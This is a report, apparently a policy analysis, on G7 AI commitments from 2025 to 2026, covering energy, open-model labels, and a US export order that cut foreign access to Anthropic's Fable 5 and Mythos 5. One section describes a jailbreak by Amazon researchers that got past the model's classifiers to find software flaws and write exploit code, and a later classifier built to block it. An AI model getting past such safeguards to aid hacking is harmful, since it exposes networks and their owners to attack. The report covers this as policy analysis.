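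On energy, the leaders acknowledged that AI would put pressure on electricity grids and "produce negative externalities", meaning costs that fall on other people, such as pollution. They told ministers to deliver a work plan by the end of the year. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, supplied analysis for this part of the statement, according to its *Canada 2025*.

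Developing countries got the least. The leaders wrote that they "hear the concerns" of countries that fear exclusion, and promised to align existing projects, such as Italy's AI Hub for Africa and a German training programme. "Interested" members planned to strengthen a group of funders, but the leaders did not name those members or specify an amount in the statement.

Kirton counts 47 commitments in the statement, more than a third of the summit's total. The count makes the statement look more ambitious than it is. One guide for small firms, the AI Adoption Blueprint, accounts for four of the 47 because the leaders mentioned it in the main text and described it again in the annex. Kirton also counts "We recognize the need to respect intellectual property rights", which does not commit anyone to an action.

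### Why the emphasis moved from risk to adoption

By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments at Charlevoix in 2018 dealt with risks, but only eight of the 47 at Kananaskis did. Those eight are mostly general, and two are nearly identical sentences in favour of "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI". The word "risks" appears only once in the Kananaskis statement and its annex, in reference to developing countries being left behind.

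At Hiroshima in 2023, the leaders recognised "the need to manage risks", but the draft at Kananaskis mentioned the Hiroshima code only once, according to *G7 skirts touchy AI safety discussion*, a POLITICO report (Haeck, Djuric and Verhelst, 2025). The final text also mentions it once, in a promise to raise awareness of the reporting framework.

The change came after the 2024 summit at Apulia, where the leaders promised to help small firms adopt AI and to coordinate more closely between their AI safety institutes and between their systems of AI governance. At Kananaskis in 2025, they expanded the promise on adoption but did not renew the two on coordination.

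One explanation is the change of government in Washington. Haeck and colleagues point out that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and that Vice President JD Vance warned Europeans against heavy regulation the following month. The G7 works by consensus, so American opposition was enough to keep strong language on risk out of the statement.

Canada, the host, also wanted the change. A week before the summit, its new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*. He added that the United States and China had no desire to accept constraints, and that Canada would be wasting its time if it acted alone.

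Shamir and Khullar (2025), two analysts at the research institute RAND Europe, give a broader explanation in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*. They suggest that AI was improving so fast that governments began competing to profit from it, and that countries without their own infrastructure feared becoming dependent on others. As evidence from outside the United States, they note that the EU had withdrawn a proposed law on AI liability and was considering delays to parts of the AI Act, and that Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

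American opposition probably explains why the G7 could not agree on a strong text about risk, but it does not explain why the other members seem to have made so little effort to get one. Economic competition is a more convincing reason for that. The two causes are hard to separate, because Solomon used American reluctance as an argument for a different Canadian policy. The shift is unlikely to reflect a belief that AI had become safer, since, as Shamir and Khullar note, Anthropic had recently put its Claude Opus 4 model under its second-highest safety classification.

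### The Toronto plan for energy

The G7 energy ministers (2025) delivered the Energy and AI Work Plan in Toronto on 31 October 2025, two months before the leaders' deadline. Australia, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed it. Kirton finds 21 commitments in the plan's eight points.

The ministers' strongest promise was to work with industry and others to "ensure access" to reliable and affordable energy for AI data centres. They set no target for new power stations, grid connections or efficiency. Each country may choose its own methods "consistent with domestic priorities", so a government that wants more gas plants and one that wants more wind farms can both sign without changing their plans.

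Most of the other points are about studies and exchanges. The ministers promised to identify proven solutions with the help of an IEA observatory, share research on smaller and more efficient models, and explore how AI could speed up the review of energy projects. They also promised to "advance the mapping of some infrastructure and supply chain risks" for critical equipment. The mapping could be useful if it showed that several members were waiting for the same scarce parts, but the plan does not commit members to buying or making any.

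The ministers agreed to look for voluntary ways to monitor and report how much energy AI models need. They did not agree to require companies to report it. The plan does not mention climate change.

At the same meeting, the G7 was willing to do more on critical minerals. Canada announced 26 new investments and partnerships, according to Natural Resources Canada's *G7 ministers advance efforts on energy security and innovation* (2025). The members probably found this easier because they all want to rely less on China for minerals. They often compete for data centres, since a company that builds in France may then not build in Germany or Canada.

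### The Montreal declaration

The G7 industry and digital ministers (2025) met in Montreal on 8 and 9 December 2025. Canada launched the Blueprint for small firms there, and the ministers published a toolkit on using AI responsibly. The Blueprint contains case studies and policy recommendations that governments "can choose to implement". Both documents fulfilled requests from the leaders, but they only provide information and guidance.

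The G7 AI Network was also operating. Its members had held the Rapid Solution Labs but were still working on the catalogue of shared tools and the plan for expanding projects. They had only begun to discuss how to measure the effects of AI in government, so it was too early to say whether public services had improved.

The Montreal declaration does not mention compute or energy. Canada's industry department, ISED, published *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a list of what each member was doing to carry out the Roadmap. The list includes public computing projects, loans, training and research. According to the list, the Canadian organisation Mitacs would follow up on the promise to expand talent exchanges by inviting proposals in 2026 under its existing programmes, partly to find out whether anyone was interested.

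Canada made firmer agreements outside the G7. It signed one with Germany on AI, quantum technology, digital sovereignty and infrastructure, and two with the EU, including one on AI adoption (Canadian Press, *G7 digital, tech ministers' meeting in Montreal set to wrap up today*, 2025). The Montreal meeting was a convenient occasion to sign them, but the agreements did not need the consent of all seven members.

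### Why the Paris text says so little about energy

France wanted the G7's digital ministers to go much further in 2026. Its press file from the Direction générale des Entreprises proposes common methods for measuring the environmental impact of digital technology, including water and metal use, electronic waste and pollution. The file cites projections that the sector's share of world greenhouse gas emissions will rise from about 4 percent to 7 percent by 2040.

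Two days before the ministers met on 29 May, French officials told reporters that the United States would not commit to tackling the environmental impact of the technology industry and did not want to discuss regulating companies, according to Herrero (2026), in *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech, regulating Big Tech*. They described the environment as the hardest subject to agree on. *Digital G7 discusses online child protection* (AFP, 2026) reports that the phrase "environmental impact of digital technology" in the name of the work area was an American "red line", and France changed it. The final heading refers to "resilience and resource efficiency".

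France had already given way on a related subject in April, when it kept climate change off the agenda of the G7's environment ministers. "If I had tackled the issue head-on, there would have been no G7," the French ecology minister, Monique Barbut, said in AFP's *France says climate nixed from G7 talks to avoid spat with US* (2026).

The accounts of American resistance come mainly from French officials, who had an interest in blaming someone else for a weak result. But the accounts are believable because they fit both the April meeting and the wording of the declaration. France also had an interest in a common way of measuring emissions, which would probably have made its data centres look good because it has plenty of low-carbon nuclear electricity.

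The G7 ministers' Paris declaration acknowledges that AI will put growing pressure on energy grids "at current energy production levels". This qualification treats the problem as a shortage of electricity, which governments can solve by generating more. The corresponding sentence in the leaders' Kananaskis statement said that AI adoption would produce negative externalities. The Paris declaration drops this from the sentence and says elsewhere that shortcomings in energy supply or efficiency could create such externalities. It doesn't mention emissions or water.

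The published declaration also has two stray closing brackets in its energy passage. Negotiators use brackets to mark wording they have not yet agreed on, so the governments were probably still arguing over these lines shortly before the meeting.

The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, defended the result by saying that France had persuaded the United States to recognise that the subject "needs to be discussed", which it had not accepted at the start, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*. Agence Europe quotes her as calling this "a huge step". But the Trump administration had already endorsed the Kananaskis statement and taken part in the Toronto plan, and both discuss the energy and resources that AI uses. France seems to have spent much of its effort on returning to a position that the G7 had held a year earlier.

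The G7 French Presidency's *Illustrative list of G7 governmental and private actors' existing practices* (2026) contains 32 practices for saving resources, ranging from energy labels to efficiency rules for data centres. Many of the European entries are legal requirements, such as compulsory reports on data centres' energy and water use, but none of the four entries that involve the United States is a federal policy. Two are academic tools, and the other two are practices of Nvidia and Salesforce.

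The ministers also noted an overview, delivered by France, of voluntary ways to measure AI's energy needs. The Toronto plan, which the leaders had requested, included a call for this overview. The next step would be for governments to choose a method and ask companies to use it, but the ministers did not promise that.

### A shared language for open models

The Paris ministers achieved more on open models. Companies often call a model "open" when users can download its weights but have no access to the data or code behind it. They may also forbid some uses. In a separate document, the *Vision on AI Openness*, the G7 (2026) ministers proposed four labels:

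- **Open source AI with open data:** the developer releases the weights, the code for running and training the model, and all the training data, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them.
- **Open source AI:** the developer releases the same things but may hold back data that it cannot legally or technically share, if it describes that data in detail.
- **Open weights AI:** the developer releases the weights and the code for running the model under an open source licence.
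- **Weights available AI:** the developer releases the same two things but restricts their use, for example by country or for commercial purposes.

If a company lets people download a model but bars its largest competitors from using it, the model belongs in the last group under the G7's terms, and the company should not simply advertise it as "open". A government that wants to run a model on its own computers could use the labels in a tender to state which rights it needs.

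The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source software, worked with the G7 on the document for three months. The French press file suggested that, if successful, this work would produce the first internationally recognised definition of open source AI. But the document is non-binding, and the ministers wrote that the meaning of open source AI "remains contested". They encouraged developers to use accurate terms but did not provide for anyone to check whether they did.

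The labels describe what a developer releases, not how dangerous the model is. A model with open weights could be harmless, or it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The ministers mentioned dual-use concerns (worries that a technology with civilian uses can also serve military or criminal ends) but left the risks of releasing weights to future work. The Hiroshima code does not cover those risks either.

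The other members had a reason to support openness because it helps protect their sovereignty. A country that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer or its government cuts off access to newer ones. The ministers, including the American delegate, listed "strategic digital autonomy" among the benefits of openness.

### AI security returns to the text

The Paris ministers also recognised that criminals and other hostile actors might use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Neither the leaders' Kananaskis statement nor the Montreal declaration had named any of these threats. The ministers' list is shorter than the one in the earlier Hiroshima code and omits nuclear weapons.

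France had wanted more here as well. Its press file describes AI security as a global common good and calls for Europe's protective rules to have influence abroad, so that no company benefits from weaker regulation elsewhere. The ministers instead agreed on a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks. They promised talks on comparing risk assessments, but no new safety requirements.

They also planned further expert exchanges on detecting AI-generated content. France contributed the Meta-detector, a free tool built by two French state bodies, which combines several existing detectors so that users can compare their results. France invited the other members to help improve it. People could at least use this tool and the self-assessment for small firms that the ministers developed with the OECD. The declaration's remaining part, on protecting minors, led to a leaders' text at Evian.

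### Chips and competition

G7 members depend on each other most for semiconductors, or chips, but the group's work on them moved slowly. A contact group of officials reported to the Montreal meeting that members needed "complementary actions" to deal with weak points in the supply chain. It proposed exploring guidance on trustworthy suppliers, ways to influence demand, and more investment. It also wanted closer cooperation between research organisations. Six months later, the Paris ministers only welcomed the continuation of its work.

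Subsidies and large public orders might reduce the members' dependence on a few suppliers, but both cost money and favour particular companies. Each government would rather have the factories at home, so officials can agree that the supply chain is fragile without agreeing on who should build the next plant.

The G7's competition authorities were also turning to AI. Their 2025 summit had examined whether pricing algorithms harm competition, and the Paris ministers welcomed plans for another, on AI inputs such as computing power, data, energy and talent. A company that controls one of these inputs could make it hard for rivals to train a model. The authorities can investigate such a company under their own national laws, but the G7 meeting only lets them compare findings.

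### What members are building

While ministers exchanged good practices, governments and companies were planning much larger projects of their own.

| Project | Announced sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | About €30 billion | Bidding opened on 30 July 2026 |
| SoftBank data centres in France | Up to €75 billion | Company pledge, May 2026 |
| Canadian public compute | C$925.6 million | Included in the 2025 budget |
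| British AI Research Resource | More than £1 billion | Expansion of an existing programme |
| Japanese AI budget | ¥196.9 billion | Budget for 2025, covering more than compute |

A gigafactory is a very large data centre for training new AI models. The EU raised the number it hopes to support to seven after strong interest in an earlier round, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. It wants more than €10 billion of public money, some of it from national governments, and expects another €20 billion from private investors. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* puts the EU's own share at €5 billion and France's planned contribution at €100 million.

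These are mostly intentions. Only about €1 billion was committed when the bidding opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). The gigafactories would give European developers more compute, but they would use American chips, so Europe would still depend on its main foreign supplier.

Europe's public supercomputers are further along. JUPITER, in Germany, is among the ten most powerful in the world, and a second European machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

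The largest figure in the table comes from a private company, SoftBank, which said two weeks before the Evian summit that it would develop 5 gigawatts of AI data centres in France. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the first phase would cost about €45 billion and provide 3.1 gigawatts in the north of the country. For comparison, Shamir and Khullar cite a RAND estimate that AI data centres worldwide might need an extra 10 gigawatts in 2025.

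SoftBank made the pledge for Choose France, an annual event where the French government courts foreign investors. Companies promised about €93 billion there for 71 projects. SoftBank's "up to" €75 billion is about four-fifths of that total, but it could spend much less. Stanciuc notes that President Macron's case for France as an AI power rests largely on money he does not control.

Canada's C$925.6 million programme is smaller but public. It is meant to increase domestic AI computing capacity, build public supercomputers and speed up the use of AI in government. C$800 million came from funds the government had already set aside, so C$125.6 million was new.

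The British programme comes closest to what the leaders promised small firms at Kananaskis, because it lets small firms, academics and public bodies use its supercomputers free of charge. Japan's budget is harder to compare because most of it covers training and research as well as computing.

### Did any of this depend on the G7?

Almost none of the spending originated with the G7. ISED presents its list as evidence that members were implementing the Roadmap, but several of the entries are older than the Roadmap. Germany's figure of more than €3.5 billion goes back to 2018. Britain launched its AI action plan in January 2025, and the EU announced its €200 billion InvestAI initiative, which includes the gigafactories, in February. Canada had already set aside most of its compute money. SoftBank's pledge followed a French sales effort, and the summit that June mainly gave it more publicity.

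Leaders' statements could plausibly help ministers protect such programmes when budgets are tight, and reduce waste by letting governments know one another's plans. Members shared their investment plans in Montreal. Evidence for either effect would be a project that a government enlarged, moved or opened to its partners because of these talks. ISED's list contains no such case among the large computing programmes.

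The G7 AI Network, the common guides for small firms and the four labels for open models would probably not exist without the G7. Italy's AI Hub, which opened in June 2025, also grew out of a G7 presidency. These initiatives may be worth having, since they cost little and some are available to countries outside the group.

Joint action on compute would have been harder because the members wanted different things from it. In ISED's list of measures implementing the Roadmap, the American entry includes exporting "the American AI tech stack", meaning the chips, models and software that American companies sell. The EU's entry includes computing infrastructure of its own.

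## The US order on Anthropic's models and the dispute over sovereignty

On 12 June 2026, three days before the Evian summit, the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest AI models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The other G7 governments had long feared that Washington could cut them off from American technology, and now it had done so without warning. They disagreed about the remedy, partly because they meant different things by sovereignty.

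### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It explained at the launch that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers screened requests to it, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those about hacking, biology or chemistry. The classifiers also looked for distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Mythos 5 did not have the block on hacking and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

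Fable 5's safety therefore depended on its safeguards. A user who got past them completely would have had the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic called the strongest of any model. Testers had not done this by the launch, although Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress in a short trial. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent every such bypass, or jailbreak.

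### The letter of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to Bloomberg (2026), which saw a copy of the letter.

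Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to firms that sell chips to China, but they usually concerned specific buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

The order also applied inside the United States. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as sending it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a German engineer visiting Boston as well as one in Berlin, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The rules do not treat permanent US residents as foreign, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. To block only the people the order covered, Anthropic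 would have needed to know each user's citizenship and, for non-citizens, their immigration status, which an email address and a credit card do not show.

The order took effect at once. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026) and chose to suspend the models for all users. Willison (2026), a programmer running a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

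The order's legal basis was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to let the Commerce Department control remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The doubts made American policy harder for allies to predict, since no published rule specified which models Washington might restrict next.

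### The American security argument

The government gave no public reason for the order at the time. Lutnick's letter did not explain it either, but he cited a rule on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House of Representatives committee in July that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He added that a testing centre elsewhere in the department assessed such risks.

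One can piece together a reasonable argument from these fragments. A model that finds unknown flaws in software could help a foreign intelligence service break into American networks. Only the safeguards kept that ability from the public, and Amazon had just found a weakness in them. If the government waited for a full investigation, an adversary might exploit the weakness first. A ban limited to Chinese and Russian users would have been easy to evade, because a spy can open an account through a company in a third country, such as Canada.

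In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the facts, describing the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws as minor and already known. It later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of the exploit. If this is right, the order kept very little from foreign intelligence services. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it published its results, while the government published none.

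The order was also a poor fit for the danger. American criminals can misuse a model as easily as foreign ones, and the rule Lutnick cited covers military intelligence in a limited set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela but not Canada or Germany. Kessler confirmed that the letter had not gone through the interagency review that licence applications receive. Some observers suspected a political motive because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. No public evidence proves this, and the government also had a plausible security reason.

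The European Commission accepted that governments might need to act against powerful models but said such measures should not discriminate against trusted partners, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe." The timing was also awkward for Washington, because its AI plan of July 2025 called for allies to build on American technology and the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American alliance on supply chains for chips and minerals.

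### How the restriction ended

Lutnick eased the order in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to an approved list of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could use it too, and Anthropic's own foreign staff could use it again. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 18 days offline.

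Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the US government earlier access to its most capable future models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote on X that his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Neither he nor Anthropic said the allies' complaints had influenced the decision.

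### The executive order of 2 June

Lutnick's letter is separate from the executive order on AI that President Trump had signed ten days earlier. In that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. The National Security Agency would decide which models had strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for new models.

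The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and existing export rules, not the executive order. Trump had disclaimed compulsory licensing, but the department required a licence for foreign access to the model, though not for its release as such.

The two soon became connected in practice. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a general release in early July. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed outside the voluntary process. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

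That think tank is close to the Democrats, but the free-market Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. Both think tanks are probably right about the effect, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best model for over two weeks will find it hard to refuse a request from the same government. The allies therefore had to deal with an American approval process whose rules they could not read.

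### Carney, Macron and von der Leyen

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded first, during a visit to Ireland on 14 June. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*), but he thought it would be a mistake to carry on without finding other suppliers. He said countries needed "redundancy" and "diversification" in the AI tools they use for security and critical systems (Hemmadi, 2026, *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance*).

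President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted democracies to share access to advanced AI. He called it a "good thing" that American officials now recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and warned that American companies could lose value if their customers' access could vanish overnight. France would also spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. His prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said more bluntly, "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners," in a speech quoted by ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*.

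Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was the most conciliatory. She told the leaders and executives at Evian that the EU and the United States "need to be strong partners in AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News, and that both would benefit if Europeans could safely use the best models. She praised American efforts to make companies act responsibly, Reuters reported, and compared testing a model to testing a plane before it flies. She wanted independent bodies to evaluate models before release and G7 countries to exchange information. Her spokesman, Regnier, put more weight on independence and said Europe had to be able to act "on its own terms".

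These positions overlapped, since Macron also wanted a stronger French industry and von der Leyen also wanted European AI. But they depended on Washington to different degrees. Carney could look for other suppliers whatever Trump decided. Macron needed American consent for the main part of his proposal but had a fallback if he didn't get it. The cooperation von der Leyen described would have been worth little to Europeans if Washington had kept the ban.

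### What kind of sovereignty would have helped?

Politicians use the word "sovereignty" for at least four things: owning models, hosting compute, controlling data and law, and having assured access to foreign models. The June cutoff shows that these are not interchangeable. Take a French electricity company that was using Fable 5 to rewrite old billing software when the model became unavailable.

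**Hosting compute.** The company would have lost Fable 5 that night even if the model had been running in a data centre near Marseille on French nuclear power, because the Commerce Department restricted who could use the model, wherever the computers stood. Amazon's cloud business said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Under the department's reasoning, an export could occur even when the model and the user were both in the United States, according to Tech Policy Press. A domestic data centre helps in a cutoff only if the country also has a model that it may run there. The large data-centre projects that G7 members announced in 2025 and 2026 therefore solve only part of the problem, and they also depend on American chips.

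**Controlling data and law.** European law can determine where the company's records are stored and what Anthropic may do with them. It could not have kept Fable 5 available, because Anthropic faced criminal penalties in the United States if it kept serving foreigners. Strict data rules can also reduce access. Anthropic stores all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse, so a government that bars foreign companies from holding sensitive data might have to bar its own staff from using Fable 5.

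**Owning models.** Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada could carry on as before, since the order applied only to Anthropic's two models. The electricity company could have moved its work to Mistral, perhaps with worse results, or to Claude Opus 4.8 or an OpenAI model, both of which remained available. A national developer would have been a modest help in June 2026, but it would matter far more if Washington restricted every leading American model at once. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, made a similar case at Evian, saying that the G7 should produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the first, so that China would not supply it.

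A downloadable model gives some of the same protection without a national developer. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 and the company had saved a copy, it could have continued its work on its own or rented computers, and no order could have switched off that copy. American export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, according to the Harvard Law Review, so the government would have had a weaker case for restricting the model. The company would have needed plenty of compute, so the Marseille data centre would have been useful.

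A user who runs a downloadable model privately can leave out the classifiers, a drawback central to the American argument. Companies and governments will therefore be most reluctant to publish the models that allies most want for cyber defence. The allies also could not have solved the June problem with downloadable models on their own, because Anthropic chose to keep the weights private.

Assured access, meaning a standing American promise to exempt French companies, would have solved the problem directly. The companies could have used the best model without a new data centre, but the United States could still have cut them off. A treaty would be harder to break than a letter from a cabinet secretary. No G7 government had either, and at Evian they discussed something closer to the letter.

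### The trusted partners scheme

At the summit's opening dinner on 15 June, officials from several delegations raised with Lutnick the idea of giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to restricted American models despite the ban on foreigners. According to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), diplomats said the partners could be countries or companies, and that they expected no statement on the subject. None of the nine leaders' texts from Evian committed the Americans to granting such access.

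The diplomats left open whether Washington would approve whole countries or individual companies. If it approved France as a whole, any French hospital or start-up could presumably use the models. If it approved companies one by one, it could check the security of each, but a French bank might have Mythos 5 while its competitor did not.

They were clearer about the purpose. Partners would use the models to improve their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. This use would have covered a bank looking for flaws in its payment system, but perhaps not the electricity company with its billing software.

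The allies were also asking for more access than they had before the order. Fable 5 had been available to everyone, but no European bank had been able to use Mythos, and the EU was still negotiating access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic had restricted Mythos in consultation with the US government, so an ally that wanted to use it needed the consent of both.

Washington would almost certainly have chosen the partners, because only the Commerce Department could waive its own licence requirement. It might have done so the way Lutnick did in his letter of 26 June, which listed the approved organisations in an annex and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An ally on such a list would have had access but not sovereignty, since Lutnick could have removed it. Arthur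 Mensch, the head of Mistral, raised a related worry in Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), saying that whoever owns and enforces common standards for frontier models can become "unassailable" in other countries.

Macron expected progress on wider access "in coming weeks", according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). The next step was Lutnick's letter of 26 June, but the "trusted partners" in it were American organisations. Lutnick lifted the controls four days later, so most foreign users no longer needed an exemption and the allies lost their most urgent reason to press for one. Anthropic was then still discussing with the government how to extend Mythos 5 to its international partners.

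It is unclear whether the governments ever turned the Evian idea into a formal scheme. Under the June executive order, the White House also runs a "trusted partner" programme that gives selected companies early access to new models, and the shared name makes the two easy to confuse. Even that programme's rules were unclear to companies trying to join, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

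Britain's experience suggests that allies had no secure status in the autumn. In late September the White House asked American developers to stop giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, arguing that the companies were American and that the United States should test their models first. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reported that Anthropic then limited the institute's access to its analysis of Mythos 5.1. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If the scheme had been working by then, Britain would probably have been among the first partners, and with a guarantee it would not have had to wait for the administration to drop the request.

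EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* reported that the United States and eight partners agreed in November to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China. That agreement is a separate matter from the allies' access to American models.

### The EU's technology sovereignty package

The European Commission presented its technology sovereignty package in early June, before the cutoff, so the order cannot have caused it. The package includes proposed laws to strengthen Europe's cloud, AI and chip industries and reduce its reliance on large American companies. When the leaders met at Evian, these laws still needed approval from the European Parliament and the member governments.

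The package deals mostly with owning models and hosting compute. Its critics say Europe remains years behind its American rivals, so a company that switched to European suppliers might have to accept weaker products. National governments also disagree about how far to reduce their dependence and how much to spend doing so, according to Bertuzzi. The cutoff strengthened the case for the package but brought no funding. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said the cutoff showed that "tech sovereignty was never abstract". He still wanted Europe to cooperate with the United States and Canada, but from a stronger position.

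### Canada and the middle powers

On 4 June, before the cutoff, Carney launched AI for All, a $2.3 billion national strategy that includes a supercomputer and other computing infrastructure under Canadian control. The strategy treats dependence on foreign cloud companies as a weakness, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. It also aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. These goals could conflict, because if most of the new users choose American models, which are the most capable, a future cutoff would hurt Canada more than June's did.

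Carney's other response is to work with middle powers, countries that can build some of the technology but cannot match the United States or China on their own. Canada and Germany signed an agreement on AI and digital sovereignty in Montreal in December 2025. They then formed a Sovereign Tech Alliance in February 2026, and in April Cohere agreed to buy the German developer Aleph Alpha, according to a summary of an article in Tech Policy Press.

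Middle powers can share the cost of a model that none of them would finance alone, and a German customer of Cohere has a supplier that Lutnick's letter did not affect. But that customer still depends on a foreign company, though one under Canadian rather than American law. Carney would probably accept this, since he wants several suppliers and has not promised that all of them will be domestic. A harder problem is that Canada, like the EU, is building alternatives to American AI while asking for continued access to it. The G7 Research Group doubts that G7 members can do both indefinitely. Washington has less reason to guarantee supply to countries that plan to buy elsewhere, although it may treat a customer with alternatives more carefully.

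## The Evian lunch with AI executives and industry's influence

On 17 June 2026, five days after Washington restricted Anthropic's newest models, the G7 leaders had lunch at Evian with executives from twelve AI companies. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all called for international cooperation on rules or standards for frontier models, preferably under American leadership. The leaders' nine agreed statements included no such plan. Their fullest text on AI was about children and built on principles their ministers had adopted in May.

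### The guests

The session was a working lunch on the summit's last day. It began at 1:55 p.m. and lasted about 110 minutes, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). The G7 Research Group's *Participants* (2026) gives the lunch's English title with "deployment" instead of "adoption". Reporters could not attend, so outsiders know about it from official summaries, remarks that companies passed on and people who talked to journalists afterwards.

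Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Macron sat between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, according to Axios' *New global order*. Trump also brought his secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had signed the letter that took Anthropic's best models offline. The leaders of the five partner countries also took part. If every leader and executive had spoken once, each would have had about four minutes, leaving no time to negotiate a text.

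Five of the twelve companies on the Japanese ministry's list are American or American-owned: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Salesforce. The other six G7 countries have one each: Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (Britain). The twelfth is India's Sarvam AI, which the ministry misspelled as "Salvum AI".

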